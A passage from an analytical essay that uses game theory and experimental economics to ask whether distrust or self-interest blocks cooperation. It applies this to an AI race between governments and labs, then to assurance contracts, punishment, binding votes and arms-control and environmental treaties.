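Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay quotes, thinks any agreement would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. One side could race ahead, and the other would find out too late. Hunter Ash, another critic it quotes, adds that a country with nuclear weapons can deter others without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with.

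Secrecy matters because it prevents each side from finding out whether the other has a reason to break out, but secrecy alone doesn't create one. At a 20% risk, a side that secretly builds while its rival holds back expects −1 instead of 0, even if nobody ever detects it. A side is tempted to break out only if it thinks the danger is smaller, cares more about winning, or suspects its rival of cheating.

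Disagreement about the danger is a harder problem. Suppose one government puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and its rival puts it at 5%. The rival will build even if it is certain that the first government won't. The first government should then build too, because its payoff is −1.8 if it builds and −2.6 if it doesn't. It is right to distrust its rival. Even a rival that also put the probability at 20% might build out of fear, as in Kydd's model.

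*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that such disagreements won't resolve themselves in time. Overfishing visibly depletes fish stocks, which reduces the reward for overfishing, and countries have repeated chances to punish one another. By contrast, a lead in AI may keep growing, the dangers are hard to see from outside, and the race may have only one round. The post therefore treats the race as a lasting prisoner's dilemma, but concedes that the game approaches a stag hunt if racing makes the winner likely to lose control. In that case, it disagrees with the essay mainly about what governments will believe. Evidence of the danger would have to persuade both sides, and each would have to know that the other was persuaded.

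Actors may also value winning much more than the example assumes. Ash says that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%. In the essay's model, 50% is the crossover if winning is as good as a catastrophe is bad. One reader of the essay thought that someone who hopes to shape the whole future according to their own values could see the stakes this way. The same reader noted that, for an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Such a leader could decide to build it even if they knew the risk exactly and trusted their rival completely.

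The options a model gives each country also matter. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other.

The essay's model favours racing partly because it assumes that the first AI to appear defeats or prevents any later one, so a second builder adds nothing to the danger. Suppose instead that each side's AI has an independent 20% chance of causing the catastrophe. If both sides build, the probability of catastrophe rises to 36% and each side has an expected payoff of −3.24. A side that holds back while its rival builds has an expected payoff of −2.6, so it should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will build.

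With these payoffs, that is true whenever each AI has more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) of causing a catastrophe. Distrust is then an obstacle only when that chance is between 10% and 11%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this range, and restraint is trust-independent above it. The argument therefore depends as much on whether a loser's AI could still do great harm as on how much the governments trust each other.

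### Cutting corners to finish first

Competitors can also change the danger by being more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety, and has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

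A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the lower of *μ*/(*en*) and 1.

Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 1.

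| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in these examples, and less enmity makes it safer. Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Openness between competitors is therefore not always reassuring, since they may learn how close the race is.

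The model also helps separate distrust from self-interest. In equilibrium, two teams with *e* = 1 that know nothing about capabilities each choose a safety level of 0.5 and have a 25% chance of success. If both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance. But a team certain that its rival would take full precautions does best with a safety level of about 0.82, which raises its chance to 54%. If it were certain that its rival would take none, it would choose 0.33.

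Confidence in the rival therefore makes a team much more careful, but not enough to eliminate the danger. With *e* = 0.5, both teams choose full safety without any agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. That trust has to make teams mind losing less, because accurate predictions of a rival's precautions would not be enough.

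*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* discusses why companies in other industries don't race to the bottom in the same way, even though drug companies, for example, also gain from reaching the market first. The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that regulation, liability and customers make these companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Liability is a weaker restraint on catastrophic risks, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

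The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation between AI developers more likely, all but one of which change the payoffs. Jervis had given essentially the same list for states four decades earlier.

| Condition | What changes | Obstacle it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Upside | Mutual cooperation pays more (R rises) | Greed |
| Low Advantage | Exploiting a cooperator pays less (T falls) | Greed |
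| Low Exposure | Being exploited costs less (S rises) | Fear |
| Shared Downside | Mutual defection costs more (P falls) | Fear |
| High Trust | Developers have more confidence in one another | Distrust |

Making mutual defection worse can also turn the game into chicken. Jervis notes that this happens when mutual defection becomes the worst outcome for both sides, and that each side then has a reason to appear determined in the hope that the other will give way.

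### Offers to stop if others stop

On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development and said that safety should come before growth, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown. *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (Geo News, 2026) named competition, the American government's reluctance and geopolitics as the obstacles.

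Ten days later, all of these companies were still building. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) recounts that the White House science adviser had told them they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous. This reply doesn't address the companies' stated problem of what happens to one that stops alone. As in the collective-risk game, a company with several rivals also needs more confidence in each of them than in the group as a whole, and it must also consider developers in other countries.

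On 6 December 2026 Amodei applied the same reasoning to countries. He wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he also wants the pause to be verifiable.

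Such an offer doesn't show which game the actor making it is playing. Mutual restraint is better than a race in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so an actor in either would make the offer. The actor in the stag hunt would keep it, but the one in the prisoner's dilemma would have a reason to cheat. Making the offer also involves little sacrifice if the other side is likely to refuse. Steps that do involve a sacrifice, like Gorbachev's, would be better evidence that an actor is willing to hold back.

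Taken at face value, though, the offer describes distrust. Suppose "very low" means 5% and the payoffs are those in the essay's example. A selfish government that had to decide without knowing what China would do should keep building unless it thought the probability of catastrophe was above about 69%. A government that put the probability between 10% and 69% would stop if it were certain that China would stop too.

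## Arrangements that reduce the need for trust

If each side offers to stop a dangerous activity only if the others stop, each may wait for the others to go first. A contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed ends the wait, because nobody takes a risk by signing early. Economists developed the theory of such contracts for much smaller problems, such as paying for a streetlight.

### Assurance contracts

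*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A lower dike is useless. The table shows what one resident gets under different rules. The payment of 10 in the last row is illustrative.

| Rule | Helps, others don't | Stays home, others don't | Helps, others do | Stays home, others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
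| No contract | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people turn up | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees to help | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Everyone must agree, and willing helpers get 10 if anyone refuses | 10 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Without a contract, fear is 100 and greed is 50. Waiting until enough people turn up removes the fear but leaves greed at 50, like the refund in the experiments by Dawes and colleagues. Requiring everyone's agreement also removes greed, because a resident who stays home loses the dike.

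Even then, a resident who expects someone else to refuse gains nothing by agreeing, and if agreeing takes even a walk to the town hall, refusing is better. In a town of 25 people, more than 33 million combinations of choices are equilibria, and the dike gets built in only one of them. If the organiser promises that, should the plan fail, everyone who agreed to help will be paid, then agreeing is best whatever the others do. Everyone therefore agrees, and the organiser never has to pay.

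Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, are more optimistic about plain refunds. Suppose two neighbours each value a streetlight at €80, and the light costs €100. Both offering nothing is an equilibrium, because neither wants to pay €100 alone. But with a refund, a neighbour who offers €50 loses nothing if the other offers nothing, and gains €30 if the other offers €50. Bagnoli and Lipman therefore exclude equilibria that would not survive a small chance of such an unexpected offer, and the neighbours pay for the light in every equilibrium that remains. Real people may not respond to so slight an incentive, and the effort of Tabarrok's walk to the town hall could easily outweigh it.

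The result also requires an all-or-nothing good. If contributions total exactly €100, a neighbour who holds back one euro loses the whole light. If holding back one euro reduced the light by only one euro's worth, each neighbour would contribute less, because part of the loss would fall on the other. A refund therefore suits a vaccine factory with a fixed price better than emissions cuts that each help a little. The refund also doesn't determine who pays what, since any split of the €100 in which neither neighbour pays more than €80 is an equilibrium.

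Governments would have to choose how many signatures to require. In a hypothetical example, a virus-detection network costs $600 million and is worth $100 million to each of ten countries. A sponsor promises $2 million to every signatory if the contract fails.

- If all ten must sign and pay $60 million each, a government that signs gains $40 million if the others sign and $2 million if they don't. Refusing brings nothing in either case.
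- If eight signatures are enough and signatories pay $75 million each, a government that expects eight others to sign gains $25 million by signing and $100 million by staying out.

Requiring all ten governments to take part removes fear and greed, but it gives each one a veto. A government that values the network at only $50 million will refuse, and the sponsor then owes the other nine $18 million. Requiring only eight lets the network go ahead without that government, but it makes free riding possible again.

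Such a contract is harder to arrange when the organiser doesn't know how much each person values the good. Tabarrok considers a large group whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. A profit-seeking organiser would ask for about half of them to sign, and the contract would succeed only about half the time, even if the good cost nothing to produce. An organiser who did not need a profit could presumably offer better terms.

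### Do refund bonuses work?

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested the idea with groups of ten students. Each project cost 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each player, who knew only their own value. Players had two minutes to pledge and could see the total grow. If a project fell short, players got their pledges back, and some projects also paid them a 20% bonus on those pledges.

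| | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects | Projects that one player could profitably have completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 | 65% |
| Bonus on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 94% |
| Bonus on first-minute pledges | 67.0% | 50 | 89% |

The last column counts projects that came so close to the target that a single player would have gained by supplying all the missing money. If every funded project passed through that stage, about two-thirds of the projects that reached it succeeded, both under a plain refund and with a bonus on all pledges. The bonus brought many more groups to that stage but did not make them more likely to raise the rest, when each player could hope that someone else would pay. It seems to have reduced the effect of distrust more than that of self-interest. With the early bonus, the share that succeeded from that stage was a little higher,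 at 75%, though the overall success rate was not significantly higher than with the ordinary bonus.

A bonus can give a player a reason to want the project to fail. Someone who values the project at 35 and has pledged 30 gains 5 if it succeeds and 6 if it fails.

A sponsor who promises refund bonuses needs enough money to pay them. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, state that if the possible bonuses don't add up to more than the project's net value, then in equilibrium the project always goes ahead and nobody collects a bonus. The 2021 experiment easily met this condition, with a net value of about 300 and less than 60 in possible bonuses, but four in ten projects with a bonus on all pledges still failed. The players also have to believe the sponsor will pay, which is why Tabarrok assumes an enforceable contract.

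Refunds are much less useful when the contribution is restraint. An organiser can return money but cannot undo the months in which a government stood down its forces while its rival did not. The governments would have to sign a contract before any of them began to show restraint, and the contract would then have to hold them to their commitments.

### Matching and forfeits

In the public goods game with four players, each unit that a player gives returns half a unit to that player. Suppose each of the other three has committed to add *r* units for every unit the player gives. The player then gets back (1 + 3*r*)/2 per unit given, and breaks even when *r* is one-third. If the others match in full, giving one unit returns two. Matching reduces fear, because no one gives alone, and it reduces greed, because a player who gives nothing gets no matching gifts.

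A promise to match works only if the player is committed to keeping it, since a player who has already received the first gift would rather keep the money. Four players who promise only to match one another can keep their promises by all giving zero, so at least one of them has to promise a definite amount.

Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, compares several ways to make such promises worth keeping. In a scheme by Andreoni and Varian, players offer to pay each other for cooperating. In one by Qin, they offer to pay if they defect. In Fligler's, players who defect forfeit something that nobody receives, so a large group doesn't have to work out who pays whom.

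The forfeit has to be larger than both greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). Fligler's example is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 11, R = 10, P = 6 and S = 1. Greed is 1, so a forfeit of 2 would remove it. But fear is 5, so two players who distrusted each other would still defect. With a forfeit of 6, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

Fligler adds that if the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is strictly dominant, meaning it always gives a higher payoff than refusing. This is slightly too strong, because a player whose partner refuses gets the same payoff with or without signing. The same small cost that kept people away from the town hall could therefore keep them from signing.

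Someone also has to collect the forfeit. Governments could deposit money with a third party in advance, but the deposit would have to exceed what they could gain by defecting. Such a deposit may be feasible for a shared laboratory, but it is hard to imagine one large enough for a weapon that a government believes will decide a war.

### Negotiating one commitment for everyone

The kind of commitment governments negotiate can matter as much as how they enforce it. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared different kinds of commitment in a laboratory experiment. According to the ifo Institute's summary, negotiations over individual commitments, as in the Paris Agreement, and over complex common commitments, as in the Kyoto Protocol, had limited success. A uniform common commitment, such as a minimum carbon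 price, may do better.

A common commitment might reduce the need for trust. In a public goods game with four players, where each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every player, a player who contributes one more unit alone pays 1 and gets back 0.5. If a common commitment makes all four contribute one more unit, each pays 1 and gets back 2. When the lowest proposal applies to everyone, a selfish player can safely propose giving everything, because nobody can end up paying more than the others.

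The advantage depends on the players having similar interests. A player who gets back only 0.2 for each unit in the pool would receive 0.8 from a common commitment that costs 1, so they propose zero. Under the lowest-proposal rule, everyone then gives zero. The others could offer compensation, but they would then be bargaining over individual payments again.

A common commitment also removes greed only from the bargaining stage. After the players agree to give 20 each, any one of them still gains 10 by giving nothing, unless the agreement is binding.

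### Treaties that countries don't want to leave

Sometimes the way other members would respond if a country left an agreement is enough to keep it in. Barrett shows this with the collective-risk game at a 90% risk, assuming that players contribute once and can choose any amount. If all six join a treaty, each pays €20 and keeps €20.

If one player leaves, the remaining five know that the leaver would pay up to €36 to save the group. They commit to only €84, or €16.80 each, and leave the last €36 to the leaver. The five keep €23.20 each and the leaver expects only €4, so nobody wants to leave. No one has to impose a fine to deter leaving, because paying less is in the remaining members' own interest.

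At other levels of risk *p*, the leaver expects (1 − *p*) × €40, so leaving is unattractive when *p* is above 1/2. A greater danger makes the treaty more stable, just as it lowered the confidence players needed when they decided separately.

Barrett assumes that the members can commit to a joint total before the outsider decides. The main justification is a principle of customary international law that treaties bind those who join them. The order matters enormously:

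| | Each member pays | Each member keeps | Outsider expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six join | €20 | €20 | – |
| One leaves, members commit first | €16.80 | €23.20 | €4 |
| One leaves, outsider commits first to paying nothing | €24 | €16 | €40 |

If the outsider can make a refusal irrevocable, the other five do best by making up the difference, since €16 is better than €4. A second player could do the same, but not a third, because the others would then have to hand over all their money. Each player therefore has a reason to be one of the first two to refuse, as in a game of chicken.

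The assumption that treaty members act as one also removes much of the trust problem, because members never have to wonder whether the others will pay. Barrett notes that it ensures the treaty selects the better equilibrium. The assumption is reasonable if governments generally keep the treaties they join, but the calculation can't show that they do.

Without a catastrophic threshold, the remaining members respond too weakly to a departure to keep countries in the treaty. In Barrett's model of 20 countries, with *b* = *c* = 1 and no catastrophe, each country cuts 20 units and gets a payoff of 200 if all 20 join. If one leaves, the other 19 each reduce their cuts only from 20 units to 19, because the cuts still benefit them. The country that left cuts 1 unit and gets 361.5. Countries keep leaving until three remain. Total cuts are then 26 units, compared with 20 under no treaty and 400 under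 full membership.

A treaty is easier to sustain when one country's departure would greatly change the outcome. If the threshold is known, a country that leaves has to fill the gap itself or face disaster, whereas under gradual damage it saves almost all of its own effort and loses only a little of the others'. Barrett finds that an uncertain threshold usually makes the treaty as weak as one against gradual damage, so members need another way to punish those who leave.

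### Who pays to punish

A fine for defecting lowers both T and P, so it reduces greed and fear by the same amount. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, any fine above 1 makes cooperation the better choice, even for a player who expects the other to defect.

Distrustful people seem to understand that enforcement can reduce the need for trust. In a 1986 experiment, Yamagishi found that they gave less than others to a public good but more to a fund for punishing low contributors. *Cooperation, Trust, and Antagonism* (Parks, Joireman and Van Lange, 2013) explains Yamagishi's distinction between "elementary" cooperation, such as buying a train ticket, and "instrumental" cooperation, such as paying for ticket inspectors. Someone who expects others to cheat has more reason to want inspectors.

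Yamagishi repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four Americans and reproduced the main findings. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese participants had, and cooperated more without sanctions. However, the two nationalities did not differ as predicted in how much they paid for sanctions, so differences in trust between individuals may be a poor guide to differences between countries.

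A fund for punishment is itself a public good (Price, 2002), so each person would rather others paid for it. In the typical experiment described in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013), for example, four players have 10 units each, and the group fund multiplies contributions by 1.5. After seeing the contributions, any player can pay 1 unit to take 3 units from someone else.

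A free rider gains 6.25 units by keeping all 10. The other players can cancel that gain by spending just over 2 units on punishment. If the free rider then gives 10 units in the next round, each of the others receives 3.75, so even a player who pays for the whole punishment gains overall. But the other two get the same benefit without paying. If the players change groups every round, a selfish player never punishes, because the benefit goes to strangers.

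People punish free riders anyway, but how well this works varies widely between societies. Balliet and Van Lange pooled 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies. Punishment worked well in Denmark and China, for example, but hardly at all in Turkey and South Africa. It raised cooperation more in societies where people trusted one another more. One reason is that in some places players also punish those who give more than they do.

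This finding and Yamagishi's concern different things, so both can hold, even though one would expect sanctions to be most useful where trust is low. Distrustful people may want sanctions most, but sanctions that individuals impose on each other work best where people can count on others to punish free riders rather than contributors. The eighteen societies also differ in many ways besides trust, so something else may explain the pattern. If trust explains it, peer punishment requires people to trust those who punish instead of those who contribute.

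A central authority can avoid some of these problems by fining people who don't support it. Low running costs also help. In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, by Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, participants could make an effort to establish a scheme of penalties, and they kept doing so when it cost little compared with the public good it protected. Governments have no such authority above them, and many sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, as when a country cuts off trade with a defector and loses that trade itself.

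Sanctions might also weaken people's willingness to cooperate without them. In two experiments by Yao and colleagues, cooperation fell after rewards and punishments ended, partly because participants trusted one another less. A later preregistered experiment by Mizuno compared groups that had previously faced punishment with groups that never had, and found no significant evidence of lasting harm. Cooperation did not last after punishment ended, but that would also happen if people had cooperated only to avoid fines.

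### Votes that bind everyone

Members can also make one decision together that applies to everyone. In the ordinary public goods game, this removes both fear and greed. A selfish player would vote for everyone to give everything, for the same reason as in negotiations over a common commitment.

A harder test is a resource whose users can't be repaid for their restraint. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave each group of five a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the total taken was 50 or less; otherwise, every later group got nothing. A selfish player should take 20 and, if given a vote, vote for everyone else to do the same.

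When people decided separately, 68% took 10 units or fewer. Yet of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group, only 4 survived the first, and none reached the fourth. In other groups, where each person proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal, all 20 pools lasted.

Median voting would produce most of the immediate improvement even if nobody became more cooperative. Suppose 68% of people choose to take 10 units and the rest choose 20. When the five members of a group decide separately, they save the pool only if all five choose 10, which happens about 15% of the time. Under median voting, they save it if at least three choose 10, which happens 81% of the time.

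But the share of people who chose 10 units or fewer also rose to 88% under voting, which raises the chance that a group saves the pool to nearly 99%. Over 15 generations, a pool with an 81% chance of being saved each time has about a 4% chance of lasting, compared with about 81% for a pool with the higher rate.

Hauser and colleagues attribute the extra cooperation to reassurance, because nobody who votes for restraint can end up with less than the others. Another possible reason is that a single vote often doesn't change the median, so people can expect to give up less by voting for restraint than by practising it alone.

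Voting failed when it bound only three of the five players. In simulations based on participants' decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. If the three bound players take 10 each, the other two can take only 20 between them without ruining the pool, so if one takes 20, the other must take nothing. Voting also worked less well when saving the pool required greater sacrifice.

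In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the comparison with players who knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. Voting still protected the pool. However, the actual limit was always 40, so a group that took 40 succeeded without being able to know that this was safe. Uncertainty also did little harm in this experiment, so the result is weaker evidence that voting can overcome the much greater harm from uncertainty that Barrett and Dannenberg observed.

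Experimenters can make a vote binding by programming a computer to carry it out, but governments must first agree to accept decisions they may oppose. Those that expect to lose the vote have the most reason to refuse. The experiment with two unbound players suggests that an agreement may give little protection if even one important country stays outside.

### What verification can replace

Forfeits and fines work only if members can tell who has broken the agreement. Verification provides that information through methods such as inspections, satellite images or published accounts. It lets a government act on what a rival is doing without trusting the rival's word.

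In the AI race described earlier, when the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a government that holds back while its rival builds ends up 0.8 worse off than if it had built too. It therefore needs to be 44% confident that the rival will hold back before doing so itself. Suppose both sides admit inspectors, who have a 75% chance of discovering a secret project early enough for the other side to catch up. Holding back against a cheat then leaves a government an average of 0.2 worse off than building, and cheating on a restrained rival also becomes less attractive. Together, these changes lower the required confidence to 11%.

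False alarms can undo this. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest government one year in ten, it has a 35% chance of going a decade without an accusation. Suppose also that 5% of governments cheat and that inspectors catch 90% of those. About a third of accusations are then correct, so a government that hears one should still be 68% confident that its rival is honest. That is enough for restraint in the 20% example but not at a 12% risk, where restraint requires 81% confidence. Letting the accused explain before anyone retaliates would help, provided the delay doesn't give a real cheat too much of a lead.

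Inspections can also do harm if they reveal how close a race is, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Verification deters a selfish government only if being caught leads to something it wants to avoid. In the same race, at a 5% risk, a side gains 0.5 if it builds alone, but each side loses 0.45 if both build. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if inspections have at least about a 53% chance of exposing it and prompting the rival to build too. But if the rival couldn't catch up, the first side would still gain 0.5 by expelling the inspectors and building openly.

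## What actual agreements show

In a laboratory game the experimenter sets the payoffs, but governments negotiating a treaty have to estimate theirs. Some of those estimates survive, and they indicate how much a selfish government would have gained by acting alone and how much if the others acted too. It also matters what each government could check.

### The ozone layer and the climate

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) compares estimates of what each treaty offered the United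 States. The Montreal estimates come from the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Kyoto estimates come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| | Cost to the United States | Benefit if it acts alone | Benefit if all parties comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (1985 dollars) | $21 billion | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Kyoto (1990 dollars) | $325 billion | About zero | $12 billion |

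The United States had reason to cut CFCs whether or not it trusted other countries to do the same, because its cuts were worth 65 times their cost even if nobody else took part. The table doesn't show what it could have gained by free riding on other countries' cuts, but if they did cut, its own cuts needed to add only $21 billion in benefits to be worthwhile. In 1978, nine years before the treaty, it banned most aerosols that used CFCs.

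On these figures, reassurance that other countries would comply couldn't have made Kyoto worthwhile for the United States. Even if every other country's compliance had depended on American participation, the United States would have paid $325 billion for a benefit of $12 billion. Unrestricted worldwide trading of emissions permits would have cut the cost to $91 billion, still far more than the benefit. Sunstein concludes that neither treaty solved a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because the country stood to gain from acting alone on ozone and to lose from Kyoto even if everyone complied.

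The benefit was low more because of the treaty's design than because the danger was small. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion, but they expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100, partly because it set no limits for China or India. A treaty that covered every large emitter might have been worth joining if the others could be relied on to comply. The Senate's unanimous 1997 resolution opposed any agreement that would harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. That is consistent with either distrust or self-interest, since a senator could vote for it whether or not they would have accepted the cost of a treaty that also bound China.

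Sunstein claims only that officials and senators saw the costs and benefits roughly this way, and he doesn't vouch for the numbers themselves. The ozone estimates count skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, and the value of slowing climate change depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to the future.

### How a trade ban changed the incentives

Other countries had less reason than the United States to cut CFCs. The European Community wanted only a freeze, and Britain was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. Sunstein thinks many governments would make significant cuts only if others did the same. Developing countries expected too little benefit to pay for cuts themselves, so the treaty gave them ten extra years and a fund that began with $400 million.

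The treaty also banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) explains how such a ban can create a tipping point. As a toy example, suppose each of 101 countries loses 30 by giving up CFCs, and 1 for each of its trading relationships that the ban breaks. If *k* of the other 100 countries have joined, a country loses *k* by staying out and 30 + (100 − *k*) by joining. Joining is therefore better once more than 65 others have joined.

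In the example, no selfish country would ever join without the ban, but with it a country joins if it expects enough others to do so. Joining then depends on trust, and requiring a minimum number of members before the agreement takes effect can deal with the remaining doubt about whether others will join, as in an assurance contract. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner which found that early adopters caused others to adopt because of the trade restriction.

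None of the climate agreements contains such a link to trade. One difficulty is that countries threatened with tariffs can threaten tariffs in return. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiment, groups linked trade to a public good less often when linking required a majority than when a single player could impose it, but they coordinated more reliably and players were better off overall.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and by the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. Scientists can check compliance by measuring these chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

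Kyoto's record is more mixed. All 36 countries that took full part in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their commitments, although nine had to buy credits from abroad. That was better than Sunstein expected in 2003, when only three of the European Union's 15 countries were on target and he thought most would fail. But the United States never ratified the treaty, Canada withdrew, and world emissions kept rising.

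The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. Almost every country joined. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. World emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015. Since joining commits a government to so little, near-universal membership is weak evidence of whether governments trust one another. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns, so secrecy is not the main obstacle to cooperation either.

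### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted American research on them to defence. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union had made no matching promise. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and it had little use for a weapon that was unpredictable in battle and cheap enough for weaker states to copy. It therefore had little to gain by keeping biological weapons and little to fear if others kept theirs, so a selfish government could give them up without trusting anyone.

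The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, extended the ban to all its members but provided for no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

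The Soviet biological weapons programme looks like greed, with one side exploiting the other's restraint, but distrust may also have driven it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later emigrated to the United States, recalled believing that the Americans were secretly continuing their programme too, and changed his mind after touring American sites in 1991. If Soviet leaders believed the same, inspections in the United States might have helped as much as inspections in the Soviet Union. The belief was also convenient for people whose careers depended on the programme, so Alibek's recollection can't establish which motive came first.

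In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. Inspections would have been difficult because a factory that makes vaccines can use much the same equipment as one that makes biological weapons.

### Nuclear weapons and the end of New START

Washington and Moscow had more success with nuclear missiles, which are much easier to count. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed 2,692 missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

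Besides inspections, these treaties had another advantage over the biological ban in letting both sides keep large arsenals. A side that secretly deployed 100 extra warheads would have had about 6% more than its rival, which could still have destroyed it in return. Being cheated would have been alarming but survivable, so neither side needed much confidence in the other. A total ban requires more confidence, because a country that secretly kept weapons would face rivals that had none.

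Inspections also couldn't preserve the treaty once relations broke down. The two governments suspended them in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would respect the treaty's limits. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades. The two governments had reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*).

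Those six months passed without a replacement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

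On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It gives no date and sets no limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals. It also reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries.

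China's argument is about the terms of a deal, not whether the others would keep it. Adding a third country also makes terms harder to agree on. Two rivals can agree on equal numbers, but if each of three countries insists on at least as many warheads as the other two combined, no limits above zero satisfy all of them. Even with perfect inspections, at least one government would have to accept less than it now wants.

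### Rivals against smallpox

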